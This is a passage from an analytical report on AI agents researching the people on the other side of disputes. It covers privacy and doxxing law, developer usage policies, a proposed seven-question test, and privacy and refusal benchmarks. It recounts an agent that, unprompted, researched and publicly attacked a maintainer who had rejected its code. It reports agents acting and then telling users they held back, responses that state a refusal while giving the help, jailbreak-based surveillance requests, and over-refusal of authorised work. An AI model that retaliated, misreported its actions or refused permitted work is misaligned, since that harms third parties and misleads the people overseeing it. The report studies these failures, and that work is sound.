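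Local rules can be stricter. East Devon District Council's *Directed surveillance and covert human intelligence sources policy* allows repeated viewing of open profiles to gather evidence only after a magistrate has approved the authorisation.

None of this binds Marsh or Dunmore. It makes sense to require more of state officials, because the state can prosecute people and take their children into care. It would be unreasonable to make tenants go to a magistrate before reading a letting firm's website. The threshold is still a useful guide because it depends on what the searcher does with the pages. Officials can look at a public page without permission, but they need it to build a record of a person from several such pages.

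Counting visits would not work for an agent, which can read a hundred pages in one session and never return. The Home Office partly anticipates this by saying that authorisation may be advisable even for a single visit if an officer plans to extract information about someone's habits, intentions or associations. Using a search tool or a third party doesn't remove the need for it. Privacy International's *Office of Surveillance Commissioners Guidance* reproduces older guidance in which the Surveillance Commissioners warned officials not to treat digital investigation as exempt just because it was routine or easy.

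### Misleading or harassing someone with the results

British courts can also act on how someone uses a file. In July 2026 the Court of Appeal ruled for Dale Vince, a green energy entrepreneur, after the *Daily Mail* put his photograph beside a misleading headline. Simkins' *Headline news* (2026) reports that the court found this to be unfair processing of his data, and confirmed that people can recover damages for such unfairness even when the article as a whole isn't defamatory. The photograph was genuine, so the unfairness came from pairing it with the headline. The same reasoning could apply to a dossier that arranges accurate items to suggest something false, although the ruling concerned a national newspaper.

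Harassment is harder to prove. In the yacht club case, about fifteen communications, a website and some posters over several months did not meet the "quasi-criminal" threshold. 5 Essex Chambers notes that the defendant's tone, which the judge called largely careful and "lawyerly", counted in his favour. Tone is a reasonable test for a human campaigner, since people who write calmly are often less threatening, but it is less informative about an AI agent, which can write calmly however relentless its campaign is.

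Threats and sustained hostility can break the law. Solicitors Journal's *Thorne v Protheroe-Beynon* describes injunctions against a man who sent threatening messages to his opponent's lawyers in a family case and posted TikTok videos about them. 5RB's *Optosafe Limited & Anr v Robertson [2026] EWHC 12 (KB)* (2026) covers a claim of "harassment by publication" on LinkedIn, which arose from a former employment dispute and led to damages and a permanent injunction.

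### Collecting public facts in the United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. Federal law regulates companies that sell background reports for decisions on credit, jobs or tenancies. California's privacy act gives people rights over data that larger businesses hold, but it excludes much publicly available information. An American roofer could usually have an agent read everything public about a customer without giving a reason or telling her.

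The Supreme Court recognised the value of practical obscurity in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989). Journalists had asked the FBI for the criminal record of Charles Medico, whose family's company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. Much of the information in such a record might already be public, but the court let the FBI withhold its compiled version because releasing it would invade Medico's privacy and reveal little about how the government worked.

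This is the strongest American authority for treating a compilation as more private than its parts, but it decides only what a government agency must release under the Freedom of Information Act. It would not have stopped the journalists from visiting each courthouse or using an agent to search any records the courts had put online.

Free-speech law also limits what legislators can ban. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.*, also from 1989, the Supreme Court ruled that Florida could not penalise a newspaper for printing a rape victim's name that it had lawfully obtained from a police report. In 2010 a federal court struck down a Florida law against publishing police officers' home addresses with intent to intimidate them. Free-speech law doesn't protect threats, but a state generally needs a narrow law and a very strong reason to ban the publication of true information.

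Stalking law comes closer to regulating the research itself. The federal offence covers repeated conduct intended to harass or intimidate someone, including surveillance for that purpose. The conduct must also cause reasonable fear of serious harm or be expected to cause substantial emotional distress. Compiling a file could be part of that conduct, but a single evening's research that the subject never discovers would rarely be enough.

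People who find information for others can also be liable for harm that results. In 1999 a man bought Amy Boyer's workplace address from an online investigation company, went there and killed her. In *Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2003), New Hampshire's Supreme Court ruled that investigators must take reasonable care when they sell someone's personal information to a client, because stalking is a foreseeable risk. By analogy, a business that offers an agent for finding people might owe a similar duty, even for information that anyone could observe in public, such as where a person works.

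### Laws against doxxing

Legislatures in several places have made doxxing a specific offence or a ground for suing. The laws differ in which data they cover, what the doxxer must intend and whether anyone must come to harm.

| Law | Conduct | Intent | Harm | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, 2021 | Disclosing without consent | To cause harm, or recklessness about it | Not required, but raises the maximum sentence from two years to five | Any personal data |
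| Netherlands, 2024 | Obtaining, spreading or providing | To frighten someone, cause them serious nuisance or seriously hinder their work | Not required | Identifying personal data |
| Australia, 2024 | Publishing or distributing online or by phone | No specific intent to harm, but reasonable people must find the way it is done menacing or harassing | Not required | Details that identify, contact or locate someone |
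| Texas, 2023 | Posting on a public website | To cause harm or a threat of harm | Not required, but bodily injury makes the offence more serious | Home address or phone number |
| Illinois, 2024 (civil claims) | Publishing without consent | For others to use it to harm or harass, with at least reckless disregard of likely death, injury or stalking | Serious distress, fear, financial loss or disruption to the person's life | Personally identifiable information |

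Only the Dutch law covers obtaining the data; the other four apply only once someone discloses it. Someone who had an agent find Prewett's home address in order to frighten him could commit the Dutch offence before publishing anything. Prosecutors would have to prove that aim, though, and a log full of searches for tribunal decisions would be evidence of a different one.

The Texas law is the narrowest. It covers what Douglas calls targeting, but not an attack on someone's credibility, so it would not cover Rathbun's post unless the post included Scott Shambaugh's address or phone number. The Australian law might cover the post, because a name counts as personal data. A court would have to decide whether reasonable people would find the post menacing or harassing, or merely rude.

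### When an agent acts unprompted

Laws that depend on intent are difficult to apply if nobody told the agent to act as it did. A court can't convict the agent, and an operator who didn't know about the post may not have intended anything. A prosecutor could more easily show recklessness, for example if the operator gave the agent a combative persona and told it to respond without asking. But someone who installed an agent with ordinary settings and had no warning would probably not be guilty of these offences.

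Data protection law doesn't usually require intent. Responsibility falls on the controller, the person or organisation that decided why and how to use the data. In the rulings Steyn reviewed, the controller was a company, not the directors who acted for it. An operator might object that they decided only to have the agent fix bugs, not to have it research a maintainer. The objection has some merit, because the definition of a controller assumes that someone chose the purpose. But accepting it would leave nobody responsible and would reward operators for supervising their agents less.

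Employers have succeeded with a similar argument about people. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the supermarket Morrisons was not liable for an employee who leaked the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta and not doing his job. The comparison with an agent fails because the employee was himself a wrongdoer whom others could sue and the state could imprison. If an agent pursues something like a vendetta, a victim can seek redress only from the people who built it, supplied it or set it running.

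A California law, AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If Shambaugh sued Rathbun's operator in California, the operator could not use the defense that the agent wrote the post unsupervised. Shambaugh would still have to prove the rest of his claim, such as that the post was defamatory, and the operator could still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else caused it.

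In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI even though ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. OpenAI won partly because it had warned users about errors and Walters had not shown that it was negligent. An operator who lets an agent publish accusations under a named person's picture, with no warning and no review, would have a weaker defence.

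The EU's new product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and can make developers liable without proof of fault. It covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, but not a privacy violation alone. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which could rule out a claim against a volunteer who wrote part of the agent. None of these laws helps someone like Shambaugh much while the operator remains anonymous.

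## Deciding what an agent may look up, keep and use

Where the law allows people to research an opponent, an agent still needs some rule for deciding what to look up. Model developers publish rules that cover private information, stalking and surveillance at length. There is much less in them about combining public facts about someone, and very little about what an agent should do when the dispute is its own.

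### What developers publish

Some of these documents list what customers may not do with a product, and others describe how the model should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is of the second kind. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the spec a target, usually up to three months ahead of what the company's models do. The privacy rule quoted here dates from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe later updates on teenagers, false premises and outdated guidance, and mention no change to privacy.

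Under that rule, a model must refuse requests for another person's private or sensitive details, "even if the information is available somewhere online". This rejects the fair-game argument, and neither developers nor users can switch the rule off. What counts as private depends partly on context. In OpenAI's examples, the model gives out the office number of Toronto's mayor but not her personal mobile number, and offers to help the user reach her through official channels. It lists estate agents with their contact details, but won't compile the home addresses and card details of a company's staff, even if that information has leaked.

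The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in effect since 12 November 2026 according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas, depends more on the user's purpose. Customers may not unmask anonymous people, compile dossiers or aggregate personal information "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm to the target". A separate clause on building profiles for sale or disclosure also applies only if the profile serves some prohibited use. The ban on tracking, which has no such condition, covers monitoring someone's movements, online activities or associations without consent, even by analysing data collected earlier. Anthropic makes exceptions for journalism and some other work. Using a staff page and a fixture list to work out where Colin Prewett will be on Saturday might well break this ban.

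Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bars tracking or monitoring people without their consent, harassing them, and using personal data without legally required consent. Google may make exceptions where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm. The policy doesn't mention aggregation.

Anthropic's purpose test also has a gap. If Leila Marsh asks her agent to be thorough and it compiles a long file on Prewett, neither she nor the agent intends to harm him, so the clause on dossiers doesn't apply unless she later loses her claim and, in anger, wants to use the file against him. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* partly closes this gap by ruling out profiles based on sensitive characteristics or "personal circumstances", whatever the motive. But someone could read "personal circumstances" to include whether a customer has unpaid court judgments, which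 a trader has good reason to check before suing.

OpenAI's privacy passage has no general rule on aggregation, but one of its examples of a bad response comes close. In it, the model plans to collect employees' names from networking sites, guess their email addresses and look up their homes on a property map. OpenAI also lets a model reorganise personal information that the user supplies, such as an alumni directory, reasoning that this adds little risk when the user already has the content. That argument is reasonable for one directory but poor for ten pages about Prewett, because the user would gain a conclusion that none of the pages contains. However, OpenAI forbids the model to infer missing parts of restricted material, which might cover some of these conclusions.

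None of these rules explicitly covers an agent researching someone who has turned it down. The closest are OpenAI's general limits on a model's goals, which allow it to pursue only what its instructions entail and specifically exclude self-preservation and vigilantism. If a user is having trouble with a colleague, the model may offer advice but must never message the colleague on its own initiative. An agent that followed these limits would not have attacked Scott Shambaugh unprompted.

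OpenAI's rules would restrain the agent less if its operator had ordered the attack. The rule against gratuitous abuse and harassment is a default, which a user can explicitly override if no other rule forbids the result. The privacy rule would still apply, but it concerns answering requests, so it is less clear what it requires of an agent that reads about someone for its own use. OpenAI's examples of side effects an agent should minimize include sending emails and deleting files, but not reading about a third party.

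Anthropic makes users responsible for whatever their agents do through tools and browsers. An operator like MJ Rathbun's would therefore be responsible for a post they had never read. The penalty is a warning, restricted use or the loss of an account, which matters little to someone who already switches between providers.

### Seven questions in order

The test below is a synthesis of these rules, the professions' rules and contextual integrity. No developer or profession has adopted it.

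| Question | Proceed if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Whose dispute is it? | It is the principal's | Ask the principal if this is unclear. If the dispute is the agent's own, narrow the research to the record of the dispute. |
| 2. What decision does the information serve? | The principal has a specific decision to make | Ask the principal. Stop if the aim is to frighten, shame or punish. |
| 3. Is the fact about the matter or the person? | It is about the matter | Narrow the search to any personal fact the decision can't do without, and stop looking for others. |
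| 4. Is there a less intrusive source? | There isn't | Narrow the search to that source, which may be the counterparty. |
| 5. Would joining facts reveal something new and sensitive? | It wouldn't | Stop, or ask the principal if the decision depends on it. |
| 6. What use follows? | The information goes to the counterparty or to whoever decides the dispute | Narrow it to what a wider audience needs. Stop if it would serve as a threat. |
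| 7. Who approves it? | The step is routine, or a responsible person has approved it | Ask the principal, and stop if nobody answers. |

"Stop" ends one line of research and not the whole task. An agent that stops looking into Prewett's family should still write Marsh's letter.

An agent can answer the first four questions before it opens a page. The first is hardest when another agent has given it only a name. OpenAI requires sub-agents to work within the same agreed limits as the agent that delegated to them, and by the same logic a request to look someone up should include its purpose.

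For the second question, the agent can ask Marsh what she would do differently depending on the answer. If she wants to know whom to claim against, the agent needs the company register and her tenancy agreement. If nothing would change, it has no reason to search. Her reply determines only how much the agent looks for, so someone who invents a deposit dispute to get at Prewett would receive his firm's register entry and its tribunal decisions, as an honest tenant would. OpenAI's guidance on illicit requests addresses a different use of such questions. It tells models never to ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse, which is sensible, since honest people resent the question and dishonest people lie.

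The agent needs an outside standard to answer the third question, because a model can generate an argument that almost anything is relevant. One test is whether the deposit scheme would consider the fact when deciding the claim. It would consider the firm's earlier deductions but not Prewett's football coaching. A few facts about Prewett himself would pass, such as whether he has authority to settle.

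The fifth question arises as results come in, when the agent should compare what it could now conclude with what each source states. Three tribunal decisions read together reveal a pattern of deductions that no single decision states, but that pattern is not sensitive. A conclusion about someone's health, sexuality, family, whereabouts or hidden identity is usually sensitive, and the agent should not draw it merely because it can.

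Searches also return information nobody asked for. The agent can't avoid seeing that a results page includes photographs of Prewett's children, but it can leave the link unopened and save nothing from it. It should keep the fact it was looking for, with the source and date, in a file for that dispute only, and delete the file once the claim and any appeal are over. Otherwise the fact will still be available later for purposes that would fail the test.

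Asking the principal for approval is a weak safeguard when the principal is angry. Where someone else operates the agent, as Marsh's charity does, a member of the operator's staff should approve anything sensitive or public. Anthropic already requires a qualified person to review legal documents that its models prepare for someone to sign or file, so if the charity used Claude, an adviser would have to review Marsh's claim anyway. But if an agent asks about every page, its principal will soon approve everything without reading it, a danger that OpenAI also warns about. The agent should need approval to write to Prewett's employer, but not to read a public register.

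People applying these questions will sometimes reach different answers. OpenAI says much the same about its decision rubrics, which it describes as aids to consistency in grey areas rather than mechanical rules.

### When the agent is itself the party

An agent in a dispute of its own should follow a stricter rule. It may consult the record of the dispute. For a rejected pull request, that record includes only the request and its comments, the project's published rules and its handling of similar changes. The agent may not research the maintainer as a person, even where a human party could justify looking up one personal fact under the third question. It may not publish anything about the maintainer unless a human approves it and accepts responsibility for it.

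Although Rathbun's count of Shambaugh's merged improvements falls within the record, its search of the wider web for personal information does not. That search would have been wrong even if the agent had found and published nothing.

The main reason for the stricter rule is that the agent has no claim that a file on someone's character could help to support. Nobody owes it a merged pull request, and it doesn't lose a home or a wage when a maintainer rejects one. If its operator has a real interest in the code, the operator can take over the complaint and explain in their own name what the information is for. Rathbun's operator did neither, and usually told the agent to respond without asking.

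This argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems could ever have interests of their own. If they could, and a project had treated an agent badly, the remedy would be for someone to review the code fairly. Knowing about the maintainer's family life or supposed insecurities would be no more useful for that than it would be if the contributor were human.

The frequency of rejections also matters, because projects routinely reject coding agents' pull requests. If an agent were allowed to investigate the person responsible for every rejection, volunteers who maintain free software could expect agents to compile files on them, and many would reasonably quit.

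An agent can also get into a dispute of its own while working for someone else. If Prewett calls Marsh's agent a stupid bot, the agent may keep researching Marsh's deposit for her, but the insult has no bearing on the deposit and so gives the agent no further reason to look into Prewett.

The best objection is that agents should be able to document unfair treatment. A maintainer has power over who contributes and may reject good work out of dislike or self-interest, which deprives the software's users of a real improvement. The agent has the full exchange and can compare hundreds of past decisions that no human contributor would have the patience to read. Telling it to keep quiet would protect bad decisions as well as good ones.

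But an agent can document a decision without compiling a file on the person who made it. It can record what it submitted and how the project treated comparable changes. The record also has to include the maintainer's stated reason, which Rathbun left out of its comparison. The agent can then give the record to its operator, who can decide whether to send it to the people who run the project, so that the project doesn't receive an automatic complaint after every rejection.

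The objection is harder to answer when the evidence of unfairness may lie outside the record, for example if the maintainer works for a company that sells a rival product. Under the stricter rule, the agent could report that the decision looks inconsistent but could not search for the maintainer's employer. The operator could ask the project whether anyone involved had a conflict of interest, and the project could look into it. Some real conflicts would stay hidden, but that would do less harm than letting every rejected agent search for an improper motive, because an agent that looks for one will usually find something it can present as one.

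### Three cases with fairly clear answers

Suppose Judith Kerslake, whose roof still leaks, is deciding whether to sue her roofer, Ray Dunmore. She lives somewhere that licenses roofers, and she asks her agent whether he has a licence and any court judgments against him. The agent should look up both, because licensing registers exist so that customers can check them, and unpaid judgments suggest that she might win and still not be paid. It should also confirm that any judgment it finds concerns this Ray Dunmore, and ignore his divorce if the same court index lists it.

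The case of a maintainer who rejects an agent's code is nearly as clear. The agent may read the project's rules and past decisions, ask what would make the change acceptable, and pass a complaint to its operator, but it should do nothing more.

In the third case, an online shop refuses a refund and the customer has only the name of the customer-service worker who sent the refusal. The customer's agent should put the worker's name and the time of the chat in the complaint, so that the shop can find the conversation. It should not look for the worker's surname, social media or home town. The worker almost certainly didn't write the refund policy and may have no power to depart from it, so learning more about them would only give the agent a way to frighten them. The shop's complaints department, the customer's bank and any ombudsman are better routes. Even if the worker was abusive, the agent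 doesn't need to identify them, because the employer can do that from the chat.

Prewett manages the firm and made the decision about the deposit himself, so his conduct as a manager is part of the matter, though his private life still isn't.

### Three cases where reasonable people differ

Someone who sues a private individual generally has to get the court papers to that person, and may not know where the person lives. OpenAI's privacy rule appears to forbid supplying a home address, and OpenAI allows no exception for a good cause. This protects people hiding from an abuser who claims to have papers to serve. It also obstructs an honest claimant without a lawyer, who may be unable to start a case.

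The fourth question in the test helps with part of this. If the defendant is a company, the agent can use its registered office. If the defendant is an individual, the agent can direct the claimant to a process server, who can find the address and deliver the papers without revealing it to the claimant. It can also direct the claimant to the court, which may permit another way of serving the papers. A process server charges a fee, though, and some people will think a claimant with a genuine case shouldn't have to pay for information an agent could find in a minute. A fair compromise would be to let an organisation such as Marsh's charity check that the claim is real and have its agent send the address directly to the process server.

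It is harder to decide what the agent should do for a stalking victim who wants to identify an anonymous harasser, because her safety may depend on the answer. Anthropic's ban on unmasking applies when the aim is to harm or surveil the target, so it doesn't obviously cover her. But a stalker whose victim has moved to an anonymous account could tell the agent the same story. The agent could also name the wrong person, as happened in Lermen and colleagues' tests, and a frightened user may act on the name immediately.

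The agent can safely preserve the messages, put them in order, note details that only certain people would know, and prepare reports to the police and the platform, which may hold account records that no web search would reveal. The disagreement is over whether it should also search the web and propose a name. Someone the police have already ignored has a strong argument that it should. On balance, the agent should leave that step to a person who can check both her account and the match, such as a lawyer or a trained victims' advocate, and should help her find one quickly. Anyone who thinks such help is rarely available will disagree about where the agent should stop.

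The third question is hardest in custody cases, because the court is deciding what is best for a child, and a parent's character and home life are relevant to that decision. A mother may need to show that her former partner drinks before driving their son home. Lawyers may read an opponent's public pages for evidence like this, and without it the court might make a dangerous decision. But former partners also have more reason than most people to misread each other, and one may want the file in order to control the other.

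One defensible answer is to let the agent search for information about a specific concern that a lawyer has agreed is relevant, and record what it finds with dates and context. It should not check the father's accounts every day, which would amount to the monitoring without consent that Anthropic and Google prohibit. It also should not combine his posts, his new partner's posts and his bank holidays into an account of how he lives. Some family lawyers would probably find this too restrictive, since a pattern of drinking shows up only over time. Others might prefer that agents did no such research and left it to someone the court appoints, because the father's agent will soon be compiling the same kind of file on the mother.

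### Does restraint favour people who can pay?

With a free agent, a tenant like Marsh can do research that once only the firm could afford. The objection to strict rules like these is that they would take that research away from Marsh, while the firm could still hire an investigator.

Much of what Marsh needs would pass the test, however. Company records, tribunal decisions and the firm's own published promises are about the matter, and finding them used to take hours or a solicitor. The objection would fully apply to an agent that refused to look up anything about a named person. But codes of conduct for lawyers and investigators also restrict most of what the test rules out, so the test doesn't put her far behind an opponent whose investigators follow those codes.

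Removing the limits wouldn't make the two sides equal either, because the firm can run agents too. It can also give them larger budgets, which led to better results in Paleka and colleagues' study, and it already has Marsh's payslips and references. A private person usually has more to fear from a dossier than a company does, since a company has no children, medical history or home address to expose.

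The objection is still right on two points. Some investigators break the rules, and a tenant whose agent follows the rules is at a disadvantage until somebody enforces them, which may be too late for her case. Restrictions in commercial products also apply only to the people who use those products. Someone with the skill or money to run an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and modify, can remove its restrictions.

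In the address and harassment cases, a person who cannot afford a professional may also have a legitimate need that the test allows only a professional to meet. Developers could reduce this disadvantage by giving wider permissions to organisations that can check a claim and take responsibility for the result, such as housing charities, legal aid clinics and domestic violence services. Anthropic already lets approved users apply for adjusted safeguards in cybersecurity and the life sciences. A similar arrangement for research on people would let an adviser at Marsh's charity authorise, at no cost to her, a search that the agent should not make on her word alone.

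## Measuring restraint without rewarding refusal

Rules about what an agent may look up are of little use unless someone can check whether it follows them. Reading what the agent produces isn't enough, because an agent that has compiled a file on Colin Prewett can still send him a polite letter about Leila Marsh's deposit.

A different flaw of counting bad behaviour is that an agent can score well without showing restraint. If a tester asks an agent 100 times for private facts about an opponent and counts how often it supplies them, an agent that refuses every request of any kind gets a perfect score. So does an agent that tries and finds nothing true. Meta AI, for example, refused none of Chen and colleagues' profiling requests, but fewer than 1% of the facts it returned were correct.

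A fair test therefore needs some requests that the agent should carry out. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) has four types of scenario, and sharing someone's address or bank details is right in only one of them. A model fails that type if it always withholds, and the other three if it always shares. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair differ in a single detail, so that the agent should act in one and hold back in the other, and it passes only if it gets both right. An agent that always refuses scores 0%, and the best of the 17 models tested scored 59.5%.

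### What agents collect on harmless errands

Privacy researchers did not at first examine what agents collect. ConfAIde, a 2024 test, uses questions based on contextual integrity to test whether a model can identify when sharing a fact is appropriate. PrivacyLens, from the same year, found that answers to such questions poorly predict what a model does as an agent. Later tests therefore checked what agents send out.

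Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyPeek*, who recount this history, measured the acquisition stage instead. They gave agents 1,182 routine office tasks in 16 fields, including healthcare, finance and law. Before running any model, they wrote down the minimum information each task needs. An item counts as part of the minimum only if the agent could not complete the task correctly without it. They then searched the records that the agent's tools returned for personal data outside that minimum. The cases cover seven ways of collecting too much:

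| Behaviour | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an unrelated file with an ordinary name | 217 | Reading a staff roster while checking a patient's glucose |
| Opening an unrelated file with a sensitive name | 158 | Reading a password file while sending a project update |
| Opening the same document in another format | 145 | Reading the spreadsheet behind a scholarship report, which adds psychiatric details |
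| Loading records from the wrong period | 138 | Loading a patient's full history when asked for today's readings |
| Requesting more fields than the task needs | 218 | Retrieving an ID number and home address with two laboratory results |
| Opening a source marked confidential | 163 | Reading a judge's private notes before a trial |
| Collecting evidence for a sensitive inference | 143 | Retrieving purchases that suggest a customer is pregnant |

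The main measure is the content exposure rate, or CER:

CER = cases in which the agent acquired out-of-scope data ÷ all cases

An agent that refuses everything has a CER of zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore add the helpful content exposure rate, or HCER, which counts only the tasks that the agent completed:

HCER = completed cases in which the agent acquired out-of-scope data ÷ all completed cases

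Suppose an agent refuses 60 of 100 tasks and completes 40, collecting too much information in 20 of the completed ones. Its CER is 20% (20 of 100 tasks), but its HCER is 50% (20 of 40 completed tasks). If it refuses all 100, its HCER is undefined because there are no completed tasks to divide by.

The next table gives the results for ten agents. The last column, calculated from the paper's breakdown of outcomes, shows how often an agent that had collected too much information kept all the sensitive details out of its answer.

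| Model | Tasks completed | CER | HCER | Over-collection that the answer did not reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.5% | 6.8% | 7.6% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.8% | 16.0% | 17.2% | 81% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.6% | 29.4% | 30.5% | 92% |
| Qwen3 4B | 71.3% | 10.6% | 13.3% | 77% |
| Qwen3 14B | 79.5% | 18.4% | 19.4% | 77% |
| Qwen3 30B | 80.0% | 21.1% | 23.1% | 88% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.8% | 27.8% | 30.8% | 78% |
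| GPT-5.1 | 85.7% | 20.6% | 22.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.5% | 52.0% | 53.9% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.0% | 48.2% | 48.7% | 69% |

For every agent, someone who read only the answers would have missed most of the over-collection. The correction for unfinished tasks was at most about three percentage points.

An agent can also disclose what it has read later. After each task, Zhang and colleagues took away the agent's tools and asked a pointed question about the sensitive item. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 was checking a customer's loan application when it read that an unrelated applicant's immigration status was unclear. It left this out of its answer but gave the man's name and status when asked. Across all the cases, the agents disclosed a sensitive item under questioning between 17% and 58% of the time, though for some of those disclosures no over-collection had been detected.

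Agents that completed more tasks also tended to collect more. The rank correlation between task completion and CER was 0.818, where 1 means identical rankings. Ten agents from four model families are a small sample, and a weak agent may collect little because it gets stuck. GPT-5.1 is an encouraging exception. It completed about as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4 but over-collected less than half as often, so a capable agent doesn't have to over-collect at Claude's rate.

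Telling agents to respect privacy helped only partly. On Llama 3.3 70B, a prompt to think about whether the content was private cut the CER from 29.4% to 22.9%. Assigning the model a privacy-aware role cut it to 20.6%, and listing the protected categories, such as health and financial records, cut it to 16.8%. That most explicit prompt cut the rate from 20.6% to 11.8% on GPT-5.1 and from 48.2% to 36.5% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate stayed above half its original level on all five models tested. The prompt also told models to refuse some requests about named people, and these figures include tasks the models didn't complete, so part of the improvement may come from refusals.

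PrivacyPeek uses synthetic records and benign tasks in which nobody is angry and no user wants the extra information. An agent that carelessly reads too much in a hospital database might behave better or worse when Marsh urges it to find out everything about Prewett. The strict minimum would also be a poor standard for a dispute, because it excludes information that is useful only for confirmation. Marsh's agent should check that a court judgment concerns the right Colin Prewett, but under PrivacyPeek's rule that check could count as over-collection.

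### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Most safety tests give a model a harmful request in a chat and record whether it refuses. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether models still refuse when they have tools. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, in matched sets of three: a plain chat request, the same request with tools available, and a version with both tools and added pressure. They used fixed rules to check each tool call for forbidden actions, such as requesting protected health data or leaving out a required approval.

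Their main measure is the share of harmful requests refused in chat for which the model made an unsafe call once it had tools. Under ordinary prompting, this ranged from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3 14B, even though Qwen had refused 75% of the harmful requests in chat. A safety reminder cut Qwen's rate from 63% to 39% and Gemma 3 27B's from 25% to 3%.

Command R's low score mostly reflects how seldom it uses tools. It called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools on only 40% of the benign requests, compared with 83% for Llama 3.1 70B.

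Gupta and colleagues found something similar inside the models. A pattern of internal activity associated with refusal was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. When the researchers restored it to its chat level, some unsafe tool calls disappeared, and in most of those cases the model made no call at all. At least 80% of the calls the models still made were unsafe.

The five models were open-weight and had 7 to 70 billion parameters, so the exact rates are weak evidence about today's leading agents. The prompts with tools also named specific tools, so the wording changed along with the setting. However, *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, found that tools increased refusal failures whatever the length or format of the prompt, which suggests that wording isn't the whole explanation. *Tool Mediation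 Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) tested requests to send someone private information about a third person, which is closer to research on an opponent. Models refused these requests less often when they had to use a tool, though the size of the drop varied.

A response can state a refusal and still provide the help. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain and Vincent (2026) put 110 surveillance requests to ChatGPT's public website between March and May 2026, half of them direct and half using jailbreaks. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 direct requests. Across both kinds, it helped with 12 of the 17 requests about profiling or locating individuals. In one of these, it described how to infer people's politics from their writing, then said it couldn't provide a runnable script. Four other responses stated a refusal but included working code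 for a narrower version of the task, and two widely used automatic graders scored all four as harmless or nearly harmless.

These figures aren't a general compliance rate. Hussain and Vincent developed the prompts by trial and error to show what ChatGPT could produce, ran each one once in a fresh session, and relied on a single human annotator. Some of the requests had legitimate uses, and the study had no matched set of plainly acceptable requests, so it can't show whether ChatGPT distinguishes a stalker's request from a journalist's.

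Agents can also act and then claim they held back. In 2.6% of the runs where Liu and colleagues' agents should have held back (115 runs), the agent acted and then told the user it had not. For GPT-5.1, this happened in about one in ten runs where the task involved changing something, such as sending an email. A tester who relied on the agent's account would have recorded these runs as successes.

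### Refusing too much

Over-refusal means declining a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. The clearest example for research on people comes from *TOOLSMITH* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that writes new search tools for agents and tests it on questions about images. Some of the questions asked who was in a photograph or where a researcher worked. GPT-5 declined such questions even when the answer was a widely published fact about a public figure, and the grader marked each refusal as wrong. On one test, GPT-5 with search tools scored 55%, behind the much smaller Qwen3-VL 32B at 63%. *TOOLSMITH* gives refusals as a reason for such results but doesn't report how often they occurred. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

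Older tests of over-refusal no longer reveal much. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models now answer nearly all the harmless questions in the classic tests. But those tests mostly use single questions in a chat, and agents still refuse a good deal of legitimate work.

*AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 1,000 sets of four related tasks. The two most important tasks in each set are one that looks risky but is authorised and one that looks routine but is forbidden. The table shows some of the results.

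| System | Risky-looking authorised tasks completed | Routine-looking forbidden tasks handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| GPT-5.5 running in OpenClaw | 36.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8 27B, uncensored version | 90.2% | 66.4% |

On forbidden tasks alone, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 are indistinguishable, but Kimi completed twice as much of the authorised work. Some of the unfinished tasks will be failures of skill, so the gap doesn't measure over-refusal alone. Still, the same GPT-5.5 model completed more of the authorised tasks in OpenClaw, with no loss of safety.

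Over-refusal and unsafe completion don't have to trade off against each other, since a model that misjudges requests can make both errors. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in long conversations with tools and recorded correct refusals separately from over-refusals. In its preliminary results, GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest rates of both over-refusal (7%) and unsafe completion (2%), while Mistral Large 3 had the highest (33% and 58%).

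A model's refusal rate is a poor measure of its judgement. *PowerBench* (2026) tested 24 models on requests to shift power from one party to another. Their average refusal rates ranged from 1.3% to 35.2%, and the models ranked in much the same order for each type of request, so some models seem to refuse more often in general. Asking a model to reason about a request doesn't show what it will do, either. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison and Manuali (2026) asked models for help getting round rules that were unjust, absurd or open to a fair exception. The models refused 75.4% of the requests, though in most of their responses they engaged with the reasons the rule was indefensible.

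### A matched test for disputes

None of these tests centers on a dispute. This section proposes a design that borrows from several of them and tries it on two invented agents.

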